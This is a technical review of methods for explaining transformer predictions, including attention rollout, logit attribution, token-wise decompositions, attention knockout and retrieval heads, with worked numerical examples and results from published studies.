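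Abnar and Zuidema evaluated both methods on a six-layer model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token, ranked the words by how much this changed the probability of the right answer, and compared that ranking with each method's scores. In the top layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In layer 1, where rollout differs from raw attention only by the residual adjustment, rollout did worse (0.32 compared with 0.69). On a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, they compared the methods' scores with gradients instead of the effects of replacing words, and no correlation exceeded 0.14. The best evidence for rollout therefore comes from one small model on a narrow grammatical task.

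### What rollout assumes

The equal split between attention and the residual stream is a convention, and the scores depend heavily on it. If attention received all of each row in the example, the scores of a, b and c would be 0.72, 0.08 and 0.20. If it received a fifth, they would be 0.03, 0.13 and 0.84. Token a scores higher than b once attention's share passes about 56%, so a small error in the assumed 50% can reverse their order.

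Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much of a position's output comes from other positions by comparing the lengths of the vectors that each attention block combines. Other positions contributed an average of 18.8% in BERT-base, compared with 48.6% under rollout's assumption. The residual vectors were much longer than the attention outputs, and normalisation reduced the effect of attention further. The contribution from other positions ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%. It was relatively higher for masked words, which BERT has to fill in, in the middle and later layers. A decoder's last position also has to produce a missing word, so the average may understate how much other positions contribute to it.

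A fixed split between attention and the residual stream doesn't fit decoders either. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*) measured the length of each block's output relative to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. This ratio fell sharply around the middle of the network, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. A rollout that uses the same split in every layer would probably overstate the mixing in much of the upper half.

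Because rollout averages the heads and ignores their values, it can also create paths that the model never uses. Suppose each state in the example has two components, and layer 1 writes information from a into b's second component. If the layer 2 head's value matrix uses only the first component, nothing from a reaches c along this path. Rollout would still score a at 0.18, because it multiplies only the attention weights. Like raw attention, it can't show that a word counted against the output.

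Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward networks. Before the next layer attends to a position, these networks can amplify or erase the information it has absorbed. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) addresses part of this problem with Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much another position's state changes by the end of the layer. The paper reports that Value Zeroing is more faithful than earlier methods. Other methods go further and trace each input token's contribution through the actual vectors.

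### Rollout under a causal mask

Abnar and Zuidema's model had no causal mask. They warned that in a decoder both methods would be biased towards early tokens. The first position can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there, while later positions pass some of their share to earlier ones at every layer. They suggested adjusting for how many positions each token can attend to.

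If every head in a 12-layer model divides its attention equally among visible positions, and half of each row is assigned to the residual path, rollout on a three-token text gives the first token 0.94, the second 0.05 and the last 0.01, whatever the words are. Attention sinks should shift weight to the first token in fewer layers, and rollout ignores the short value vectors that limit what a sink contributes.

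Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a general version for attention without residual connections or feed-forward networks. As layers are added, the product of the attention matrices converges on the first token. Restricting attention to a window of recent tokens slows the convergence but doesn't prevent it.

As the rows of a rollout matrix converge, each position's map also becomes less specific to that position. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows. It is 0 when every position has the same map, and about 0.06 in the 12-layer example. They found that it fell with depth in transformers that predict people's age from metabolic measurements. They treat rollout as a diagnostic of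 how attention spreads rather than as a faithful attribution of the model's output.

In a decoder, rollout also gives the same map for every candidate next token, so it can't explain why the model predicted "Paris" rather than "Rome". *AtMan* (2023) describes an attempt to adapt rollout by appending the target answer to the prompt and combining the attention from the answer's positions. On SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers appear in an accompanying passage, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's method of manipulating attention. This measure assumes that some text is the right text to highlight, so it is closer to a test of whether a method finds text that supports the answer than of whether it finds text that influenced the prediction.

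### Positions that collect information for later use

Some positions collect information from others, and the last position uses what they collected. An attention map then shows where the information was stored, not where it came from. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that models given words split into single characters rebuilt whole words in their internal states. At the best layer, between 51.1% and 96.8% of the words were recoverable, depending on the model and dataset. A letter highlighted on the map may therefore be at a position that holds a whole word. In factual recall, the last token of a subject's name can also collect information in this way.

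Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, studied this in few-shot prompts, which show a model some worked examples before the real question. A prompt might contain a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", another followed by "Sentiment: Negative", and then a new review followed by "Sentiment:", where the model has to predict the label from the last position. The researchers multiplied attention weights by their gradients, and the results suggested that information moved mainly from the example texts to their labels in early layers, and from the labels to the last position in later layers. This matches the pattern of a, b and c in the rollout example.

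To test the first step, Wang and colleagues stopped the label words from attending to earlier text. Doing this in the first five layers changed the outputs of GPT2-XL and GPT-J considerably. Doing it in the last five layers, or to random other words instead, had little effect.

Their compression experiment is the most direct evidence against the premise. They removed the examples and gave the model only the stored states of the label words and of formatting words such as "Review:". For comparison, they supplied the same words as plain text. The table shows averages for GPT-J over four classification tasks.

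| What replaced the examples | Same label as with the full prompt | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (full prompt) | 100% | 56.8% |
| States of label and formatting words | 89.1% | 55.6% |
| The same words as text | 53.5% | 40.8% |
| States of formatting and random other words | 49.0% | 31.5% |
| Best of 20 such random choices | 71.1% | 52.3% |

The second and third rows involve the same printed words, but the states worked much better because the model had computed them while the examples were visible. This information also collects at positions other than the label words, since the best random choice came within about three points of the label words' accuracy.

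The evidence for the second step, from the labels to the last position, is weaker. In later layers, the last position's weights on the label words predicted the model's answer with an AUC-ROC near 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the answer may already have been determined before the last position attended to the matching label. Wang and colleagues partly address this by training multipliers for these weights, which raised GPT2-XL's average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%. This shows that the weights can affect the answer, but because the multipliers were applied in every layer, it doesn't show that the late-layer weights matter in an unmodified model.

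Csordás and colleagues give a reason to doubt that later positions draw much from earlier ones in the late layers. When they skipped a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier positions only, the computation at later positions barely changed, except for some layers at the very top. In two examples with the 8-billion-parameter version, replacing a token's state with an uninformative average made little difference after the middle of the network. Those tests used mathematical and two-step questions, while Wang and colleagues studied classification, mostly in models of up to 6 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues also found similar patterns in LLaMA-33B on film reviews, even after replacing the labels with "A" and "B". A reader of a heat map would see only those letters, although their positions held information from the reviews.

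## Rebuilding the prediction from attention-weighted values

Several methods replace the attention map with a measure of how much each attention-weighted value vector raised or lowered the logit of a particular next token. They multiply each value vector by its attention weight and trace the result to the output. These contributions can sum exactly to the model's logit for that token because a transformer builds its final state mostly by adding vectors.

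### The logit as a sum

The final state of the last position is the sum of its token's embedding $e$, the value contributions $c_j$ of every head in every layer, and the output $f$ of every feed-forward network. The model normalises this state before it computes logits. In many recent models, it divides the state by its root mean square $r$ and multiplies each component by a learned gain $g$. The division isn't linear, because $r$ depends on all the parts together. But if we hold $r$ at the value it had in the actual run, the gap between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" becomes a plain sum:

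$$\text{gap} = e \cdot w' + \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{j} c_j^{(l,h)} \cdot w' + \sum_{l} f^{(l)} \cdot w', \qquad w' = \frac{g \odot w}{r}$$

The sums run over layers $l$, heads $h$ and positions $j$. As before, $w$ is the unembedding vector of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", and $\odot$ multiplies component by component. Bias terms, in models that have them, add a constant. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues apply this kind of sum to GPT-2 and other decoder-only models in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023). Researchers call the contribution of a single head or layer its direct logit attribution.

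The sum assumes that $r$ is fixed, so it describes each part at the scale it had in the full computation, not the scale it would have had alone. Suppose the final state is the sum of two parts, (3, 0) and (0, 4). Its root mean square is 3.54, and dividing the first part by this gives (0.85, 0). Without the second part, the root mean square would have been 2.12, and the first part would have become (1.41, 0).

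Now put the invented head that attended to "France" into a small invented model and call it head A. It adds 0.685 to the gap. The embedding of the last token adds 0.1, a second head B adds −0.2, and the feed-forward layers add 1.4:

$$0.1 + 0.685 - 0.2 + 1.4 = 1.985$$

A gap of 1.985 makes "Paris" about 7.3 times as likely as "Rome". About 71% of the gap comes from feed-forward layers, whose contribution doesn't appear in any attention map. "France" supplies most of head A's contribution, but only 30% of the whole gap comes from "France" through head A.

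The other 71% may still depend on "France". The input to a feed-forward network at the last position already includes head A's output, and the network may turn that information about the country into support for the capital. The sum would then credit the support to the feed-forward network, even though "France" triggered it. Percentages can also become meaningless when large terms cancel. If head B added −1.8 instead of −0.2, the gap would be 0.385 and the feed-forward share would be 364%.

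Ferrando and colleagues found neurons in feed-forward networks that consistently favoured singular nouns after "this" or "that", and others that favoured plural nouns after "these" or "those". After "William described this", one of the singular-noun neurons raised the logit of "movie" relative to "movies".

The difference between two logits is usually more informative than a single logit, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A head that raises the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" equally doesn't change their probabilities relative to each other. When there is no obvious rival word, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) compares the target with the average of all unembedding vectors.

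### Reading one head in words

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, uses the same projection to see which next tokens a state from the middle of the network favours. It multiplies the state by the unembedding matrix. Applied to the output of one head, this gives a list of the tokens that the head most promotes and most suppresses. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) uses prompts that set a capital named in the text against the one the model has memorised. The difference between the two capitals' entries in such a list helps to identify heads that consistently favour one or the other.

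Unlike an attention weight, a projection can be negative. Ferrando and colleagues examined a sentence in which Yvette and Angie are working together and Yvette decides to give a banana to someone. In GPT-2 small, three heads used the earlier "Angie" to raise the logit of "Angie" relative to "Yvette", and two used the same word to lower it, though attention heat maps of the two kinds of head could look identical.

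But the projection assumes that what a head adds to the residual stream stays there until the end. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that this was false for a first-layer head in a four-layer model. Six heads in the third layer read that head's output and added a vector in roughly the opposite direction, typically removing about 91% of what it had written. When Janiak and colleagues stopped the six heads from reading the first-layer head's output, 91% of that output remained after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% in the normal run.

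The first-layer head still had substantial direct logit attributions. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", it appeared to raise the logit for "bottom" relative to "top". Yet this attribution hardly changed when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with 300 pieces of unrelated text, while the attributions of four other high-scoring heads changed sharply. The first-layer head raised "bottom" relative to "top" regardless of the prompt, and later heads mostly cancelled this effect. The full sum remains correct because it includes the later heads' negative terms, but the first-layer head's term is misleading by itself. The result concerns one head in one small model, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

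A head may also write information in a form that later layers can use but the unembedding matrix translates badly. In *Attention Lens*, Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023) therefore trained a separate matrix, called a lens, for each head in GPT-2 small. Each lens turns its head's output into scores for the whole vocabulary and is trained to match the model's final next-token probabilities. The 144 lenses have about 38 million parameters each, or 5.5 billion in total, more than 30 times as many as the model.

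In one example, Sakarvadia and colleagues prompted a model to correct "The apple are red", and the lens for one head listed mainly punctuation and common words. When they added an instruction to ignore everything else and print "Nazi", the list for the same head included "German", "Holocaust" and "Reich". They found the lens's lists richer than those from the unembedding matrix.

The training target is a weakness because a lens can learn a relation between the head's output and the prediction that the model doesn't use. Suppose a head's output shows only that the text is about France, and the model often predicts "Paris" in such texts. The lens could then list "Paris" for this head even if another part of the model supplied the name. Sakarvadia and colleagues suspect that a target based on the model's inputs would work better. They had not yet measured whether their translations match the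 heads' causal effects on the prediction.

### One vector for each source token

Neither projection shows which input words a contribution came from, since the state at each position mixes information from several words. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, solve this by keeping each source token's contribution separate from the start. At every position, they store one vector for each source token, plus a remainder for everything that belongs to no token. Together, these always sum to the model's actual state at that position.

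1. At the bottom of the network, each position has a vector for its own token, which is the embedding. Its vectors for all other tokens are zero, and so is its remainder.
2. At each normalisation step, the method centres every vector separately, divides it by the standard deviation of the complete state, and applies the learned gain. The learned bias goes into the remainder.
3. In each attention block, every head uses the weights it had in the actual run. For each source token $k$, it averages what the visible positions hold from $k$ and adds the result to the last position's vector for $k$.
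4. In each feed-forward block, the method replaces every neuron's activation function with its tangent line at the input the neuron actually received. The slope multiplies each token's part, and the intercept goes into the remainder along with the biases.
5. At the top, the unembedding matrix turns each vector into a list of logits.

Writing $x_{j,k}$ for the normalised part of position $j$ that came from token $k$, the third step adds

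$$\sum_h \sum_{j} a_j^{(h)}\, x_{j,k}\, W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

to the last position's vector for $k$. If the position of "good" holds something from "not", a head that attends to "good" will add it to the vector for "not". Rollout makes a similar attempt with attention weights alone, whereas this method carries the actual vectors.

A neuron that squares positive inputs illustrates the fourth step. For an input of 2, it outputs 4, and the tangent line at that point has a slope of 4 and an intercept of −4. If "France" supplied 1.5 of the input and "capital" supplied 0.5, their parts of the output are 6 and 2, and the remainder is −4. These add up to the neuron's output of 4.

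The final logits $z$ are then the sum of one list $z_k$ per token and a remainder $b$, and a token's importance for the next token $y$ is the fall in log-probability after subtracting its list:

$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{n} z_k + b, \qquad \Delta\mathrm{LP}_k = \log_2 P(y \mid z) - \log_2 P(y \mid z - z_k)$$

Suppose only three next tokens are possible, "Paris", "Rome" and "Lyon", with logits of 3, 1 and 0, and "France" contributed 2, 0.5 and 1 to those logits. The probability of "Paris" is 0.84 with the full logits and 0.57 after subtracting the contributions from "France", so "France" has an importance of 0.56 bits. This calculation requires only one run of the model.

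Oh and Schuler calculated these scores with OPT-125M, a small decoder-only model, on two collections of English text. They compared the scores for about 189 million pairs of a context token and a next token with each layer's attention weights, averaged over heads. The correlation was weak in both collections and highest in layer 1. They attribute the weaker correlations in higher layers to the mixing of states. Gradient-based scores also correlated weakly with the new measure, though more strongly than attention did.

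A weak correlation doesn't show which measure is right, and Oh and Schuler conclude only that their measure is not redundant. Averaging over heads and including attention sinks could both lower the correlation even if a particular head's map is accurate. But the test shows that anyone who substitutes a layer's average weights for this kind of decomposition will usually get a different account.

The highest-scoring words tended to be ones that often occur with the next word, as "wedding" does with "groom", and were not always the ones a person would choose. For personal pronouns, the top-scoring word belonged to an earlier mention of the same person or thing in only 27% of cases, compared with 37% when choosing the most recent pronoun. These results make the scores less plausible as explanations, but not necessarily less faithful, since the model may rely on such associations.

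### Gated feed-forward layers

Tangent lines are not enough for the gated feed-forward layers in many recent models. A common version computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(x W_{\text{gate}}) \odot x W_{\text{up}}\big)\, W_{\text{down}}$$

where Swish multiplies each number by a sigmoid of itself. Two quantities that both depend on the input multiply each other, so the result doesn't divide cleanly among the tokens. If "capital" alone produces a gate value of 2 and "France" alone produces an up value of 3, their product of 6 needs both words.

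*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) deals with this by holding the gate at its observed value. The up branch is then linear, and "France" gets credit for all 6 units. "Capital" gets none, even though the neuron would have produced zero without it. Likewise, a decomposition of gpt-oss would have to fix the choice of subnetworks for each token, and a decomposition of a model with gated attention would also have to fix the attention gates. A word can influence the prediction through each of these fixed quantities without receiving credit.

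### ALTI-Logit

Ferrando and colleagues use a less detailed method. They calculate how much each position's value contributes to the logits through attention at the last position. They then divide each position's contribution among the input tokens in proportion to how much of that position's state came from each token. They get these proportions from ALTI, a method related to rollout that measures mixing from the vectors each attention block combines.

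In their illustration, one position adds 10 logits to "time" and another adds 4. The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's state and a quarter of the second's. It therefore receives

$$10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$$

logits. ALTI-Logit adds up such scores over all layers. Without the correction for mixing, the method is simply called Logit, and it treats each position as if it still held only its own word.

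The token scores cover only what attention adds directly. In the invented model, they would divide up the two heads' combined contribution of 0.485 and leave out the remaining 1.5 of the gap. Dividing by proportions also loses detail that Oh and Schuler's vectors keep. If half of a state comes from "upon", the word gets half of that position's logits even when the head's value matrix reads only the other half of the state.

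Ferrando and colleagues tested the methods on sentences where grammar determines which word is relevant. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small scored "has" 3.1 logits higher than "have", and ALTI-Logit attributed this difference to "report". Two gradient methods and a method that removes one word at a time did not identify "report", and their results differed. Across several datasets, Logit and ALTI-Logit matched the grammatical evidence better than these three methods. ALTI-Logit did better than Logit when the relevant word was far from the prediction.

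This test assumes that a model uses the word a grammarian would use, so it measures agreement with a rule, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The disagreement with removal is especially hard to interpret, because removing "report" breaks the sentence and the model might also have had another reason to prefer "has". Ferrando and colleagues offer some better evidence from GPT-2 XL, which chose the ungrammatical word much more often when the relevant words had contributed little to the gap.

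They also used logit contributions to match words in a German-to-English translation model, as Kobayashi and colleagues had done with the lengths of contributions. This reduced the alignment error to 26.0%. They still advise against treating the method as a definitive explanation and recommend using it alongside other debugging tools.

### The network as an input-specific linear map

Golden takes the idea of freezing to its limit. In many open models, the linear layers have no bias terms, and every other operation has the form $A(x)\,x$, a matrix that depends on the input multiplied by the input. For attention, $A(x)$ contains the weights. For normalisation it contains the scale, and for a gated layer it contains the gate. If all of these stay at their observed values, the whole network becomes one matrix $J_i$ per input token:

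$$y = \sum_{i} J_i\, x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $y$ is the model's output vector before it becomes logits. In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns. Golden computes the matrices with ordinary gradient software, set to treat the frozen quantities as constants. Without this setting, the gradient matrices do not reproduce the output.

With the frozen quantities, the reconstruction is almost perfect. For models up to Qwen 3 14B, the length of the error was less than 10⁻¹³ times the length of the output in double-precision arithmetic. Another version of *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an error of about 10⁻⁶, but this figure is not directly comparable because it is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the output.

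*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also freezes the attention weights and carries one vector per token through the network, but it handles feed-forward layers differently. It calculates how strongly each token's vector matches a neuron's input weights, applies a softmax to these scores, and divides the neuron's output according to the resulting shares. Chen and colleagues instead work backwards from the logit, dividing credit at each step in proportion to each part's contribution. They limit how far credit can grow when positive and negative parts nearly cancel.

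| Method | Feed-forward layers | Do the token scores add up to the output? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oh and Schuler | Tangent line for each neuron | Yes, with a remainder for biases and intercepts |
| Ferrando and colleagues (ALTI-Logit) | Left out of the token scores | No |
| Golden | Gate held at its observed value | Yes, with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ |
| Hong and colleagues | Each neuron's output divided by a softmax | Yes, by construction |
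| Chen and colleagues | Credit divided in proportion to the parts | Yes, except where the limit on cancelling parts applies |

### Many exact sums

Once the right quantities are frozen, the parts must sum exactly to the output as a matter of algebra. An error of 10⁻¹³ shows that Golden's software did the algebra correctly, but it isn't evidence that the model depended on each token to the degree its part suggests.

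There is also more than one way to write the output as an exact sum of contributions from each word. The neuron that squares positive inputs, for example, received 1.5 from "France" and 0.5 from "capital". If a third word, "of", supplied nothing, the neuron's output of 4 could be divided among the three words in several ways.

| Rule | "France" | "capital" | "of" | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
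| Tangent line | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0 | −4.0 |
| Multiplier frozen at 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax shares | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

Each row sums to 4. The first row uses Oh and Schuler's rule, the second Golden's approach, and the third that of Hong and colleagues. The softmax rule gives "of" a positive part even though "of" had no effect on the neuron, because a softmax never returns zero. Removing only the input from "France" lowers the output by 3.75, and removing only the input from "capital" lowers it by 1.75. These add up to 5.5, so no way of dividing 4 could match both.

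Chen and colleagues make the same complaint about an older family of methods, in which different rules for passing credit backwards give different scores, with no way to tell which rule is better. Their own method follows from two stated assumptions about the architecture but still requires choices. For example, they split the credit at each head equally between the query, key and value. They report stable results across the alternatives they tried.

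### Subtracting a part and removing a token

Subtracting a token's part doesn't change the attention weights, but removing the token from the text can. A decomposition that holds the weights fixed would therefore list the first token of the invented head as weak support for "Paris", even though masking that token widens the gap.

Some words affect a prediction chiefly by changing where the model attends. For example, the text "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" should be followed by "Alice". Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 small makes this prediction. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, some heads detect that "Bob" has occurred twice, and others use this to change the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. The second "Bob" therefore helps the model predict "Alice" by altering attention weights. A decomposition that treats those weights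 as fixed can show that the copying heads took little from "Bob", but not that the second "Bob" caused this.

Chen and colleagues compared how much of this suppression several methods detect. For each method, they calculated how much more credit a name normally receives for predicting itself than an unrelated name receives, and what share of this excess disappears when the name is repeated. The share was 67% for a method that freezes attention, 89% for a related method that passes credit through the softmax, and 109% for their own, which follows queries and keys. The methods differ in the expected direction, but Chen and colleagues caution that there is no correct value to compare the results with.

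*A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) makes a similar distinction for small changes. It divides a head's response to a change in one token into a transport part and a gating part, and shows that this division still holds in a block with several heads, normalisation and a residual stream. Freezing the attention weights leaves out any response that depends on changes in those weights.

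A large part may also have little to do with the task. Chen and colleagues found that components in GPT-2's first layer received high credit on every prompt, including control prompts with no repeated name. By contrast, the components in the third to seventh layers that Wang and colleagues had identified through interventions appeared among the main contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts than on the original ones. Scores from the original prompts alone could not have separated the two groups of components.

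### The case for frozen sums

Defenders can reply that subtracting a token's term from the frozen sum is meant to measure what the token contributed in the original run, not to predict the effect of removing it. Huang and Chan treat these as separate questions. Chen and colleagues add that their scores have a definite meaning because the scores follow from assumptions that a reader can accept or reject.

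This is a good defence of the sums as descriptions, but it limits what they can support. It is true of the invented head that "France" contributed 0.6 to the gap, given these attention weights. But saying "the model said Paris because of France" normally implies something about what would have happened without "France", and the sum doesn't show that.

Golden replies differently to the complaint that his matrices are valid only at one exact input. He concedes that they change greatly even a short distance away, but a language model only ever receives embeddings of real tokens, so he sees no obvious need to know how it would behave between them. That addresses the worry about tiny changes to an embedding, but not about replacing "France" with "Italy", which gives another real input with its own matrices.

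The strongest support comes from an experiment by Chen and colleagues. If frozen sums merely added up to the prediction, they should do no better than chance at finding tokens whose removal changes it. To test this, the researchers ran GPT-2 small on 300 sentences and set token embeddings to zero, starting once with the highest-scoring tokens and once with the lowest. They then measured the area between the two curves of the model's probability for the target token. A larger area means a better ranking.

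| Method | Area between the curves | Sentences with a positive area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues' method (UNPACK) | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP, which passes credit through the softmax | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP, which freezes attention | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random ranking | −0.001 | 49% |

The method that freezes attention did worst of the four but far better than chance. However, the test does not distinguish well between methods. Information Flow Routes, an earlier method, nearly tied for first even though, like rollout, it gives each input token the same score no matter which next token is being examined.

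Hong and colleagues tested their decomposition on Llama-2-13B with factual prompts and with sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. Masking the tokens it scored highest lowered the probability of the right answer substantially more than masking the tokens chosen by gradients, average attention, last-layer attention or rollout. When they kept only each method's top-scoring tokens, all the methods performed similarly, and the attention-based ones did slightly better.

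They also used the decomposition to find misleading words in a prompt. They trained a linear classifier to detect untruthful internal states, traced its score back to the input tokens, and masked the 30% that contributed most. Llama-2-7B answered 10.2% of one set of factual questions correctly when the prompt contained false information. Masking raised this to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method that evaluated each position by its own state. The earlier method did better with two Qwen2 models on a second set of questions.

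These results justify using frozen sums to choose which tokens and heads to examine. A second run of the model is still necessary, because high scores can also come from components that contribute on every prompt. Chen and colleagues could identify these components only by writing matched control prompts, which they could not do for a task about comparing numbers. They recommend using the sums to find promising routes through a model and then testing those routes by intervening on them.

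## Changing the attention and measuring the output

Sums computed from a single run of a model describe only that run. To learn what the model would otherwise have done, researchers change something inside it and run it again, as Serrano and Smith did when they erased attention weights in small classifiers. Deleting a word from the prompt can change the states at every later position, but changing attention can target just one route by which information reaches the last position.

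### Four interventions

Researchers can block the last position from attending to a source by setting that source's attention score to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later positions. The softmax then divides the source's weight among the remaining sources. If the prediction becomes less likely, the model probably relied on what the last position read directly from that source, though the redistributed weight may have caused some of the drop. If nothing changes, the source may still have mattered, because its information could have arrived through another position or in another layer.

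Reweighting is a gentler intervention, in which the experimenter adds a number $\alpha$ to a source's score. This multiplies the ratio of its weight to any other source's weight by $e^{\alpha}$. If the output changes, the prediction is sensitive to attention on that source, but the original weight may not have been responsible for the original prediction.

Removing a head means replacing its output with zeros. The resulting change in the prediction includes all of the head's effects, including those through later layers, but doesn't show which source token the information came from. Later layers may also never have received zeros from that head in training, so it is useful to compare the result with removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

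Researchers can replace a head's output with the vector the same head produced on another prompt. This tests the effect of the difference between the two outputs. Information that the head collects from both prompts is unchanged, so the second prompt determines what the test can detect.

The table uses the invented head that attended to "France" to show how much the results can differ. Its last row assumes a second prompt, "The capital of Italy is", in which "Italy" receives the same weight as "France" but changes the gap between "Paris" and "Rome" by −3.0 per unit of weight.

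| Intervention | Head's contribution to the gap | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.685 | |
| Block attention to "France" | 0.106 | −0.579 |
| Add 1 to the score of "France" | 1.277 | +0.592 |
| Remove the head | 0 | −0.685 |
| Copy in the output from the prompt about Italy | −0.515 | −1.200 |

Copying has the largest effect because it removes support for "Paris" and also adds support for "Rome". In a real model, later layers would respond to each of these changes too.

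### Following a fact to the last position

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) used a blocking method called attention knockout to study how models complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". The prompts came from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements that each combine a subject ("Beats Music") with a relation (being owned by). The study used only prompts that the model completed correctly, 1,209 for a 48-layer GPT-2 and 1,199 for the 28-layer GPT-J.

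In each test, they blocked all heads at the last position from attending either to the subject or to the other earlier words, which express the relation. They applied the block to a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the network. If they had blocked only one layer, the same information could more easily have passed in the layers around it.

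Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, for example from 0.50 to 0.20. Blocking attention to the relation words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues inferred that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject. They found the same order whether prompts began with the subject or mentioned it later, so word order does not explain the result.

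The sizes of these effects are less certain than their order. In many prompts, the first position belongs to the subject or the relation, and blocking attention to that position substantially lowered the answer's probability whatever word was there. When Geva and colleagues left the first position open, blocking the rest of the subject lowered the probability by up to 40% instead of 60%. In GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation words in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%, but the separate peaks for relation and subject remained. An attention sink at the first position would explain why the drops were larger when that position was blocked, since blocking a sink forces its large attention weight onto other positions.

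They also tested which part of the subject the last position uses in GPT-2, by blocking its attention to all but one of the subject's tokens. The prediction usually survived if the last position could still attend to the subject's final token. The prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100% if only an earlier token was left. For "Beats Music", this would mean the position of "Music" holds what the model has assembled about the whole name.

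Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to each attention block's output to see what passes from the subject to the last position. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the final answer ranked first among all tokens in at least one block's output. This share fell to 30.2% when they cut off attention to the subject. In the subject's own state, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the candidate tokens, so attention did more than copy a word that already ranked highly there.

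They therefore describe recall in three steps. Early layers add facts about the subject to its final token, information about the relation reaches the last position, and attention in the upper layers then extracts the fact that matches the relation. The evidence comes from short prompts with correct answers, so it doesn't show how either model produces a false answer.

Newer models may carry out the first step differently. In GPT-2, cancelling the early feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token reduced the share of subject-related words among the top 50 tokens for the hidden state there by about 88%, while cancelling attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more at this position than feed-forward layers.

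### Heads that copy from the text

When the answer is in the prompt, the model can copy it instead of recalling it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the attention heads that do this copying. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short statement in a long, unrelated text and asks about it. One hidden statement said that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

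Wu and colleagues counted a head as copying a token if, when the model generated that token, the head's largest attention weight fell on the same token inside the hidden statement. A head's retrieval score is the share of the statement's tokens that it copies. They averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called it a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1.

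Only about 3% to 6% of heads in models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families passed this threshold, and 45% to 73% never copied anything. The scores of a base model and its chat or long-context version had a correlation above 0.8, so further training changed them little.

The retrieval score depends only on attention weights and the generated token, so removing heads is a separate test. When Wu and colleagues removed the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50. Removing random heads lowered scores much less. With some retrieval heads removed, a model might mention the sandwich but omit the park, and with more removed, it gave fluent but made-up answers such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

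The effect extended to more realistic tasks. Removing retrieval heads from a Mistral model lowered its F1 score on questions about recent news articles by 9.2% and 23.1% in two tests, while removing random heads made no significant difference. On reasoning and knowledge questions, removing retrieval heads lowered performance when the model wrote out its reasoning but had little effect when it answered immediately. Wu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning requires the model to refer back to the question repeatedly.

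They also observed that when a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, which is an attention sink. This suggests that a large weight on the sink in a known retrieval head is a sign that the head isn't retrieving.

### Retrieval heads in newer models

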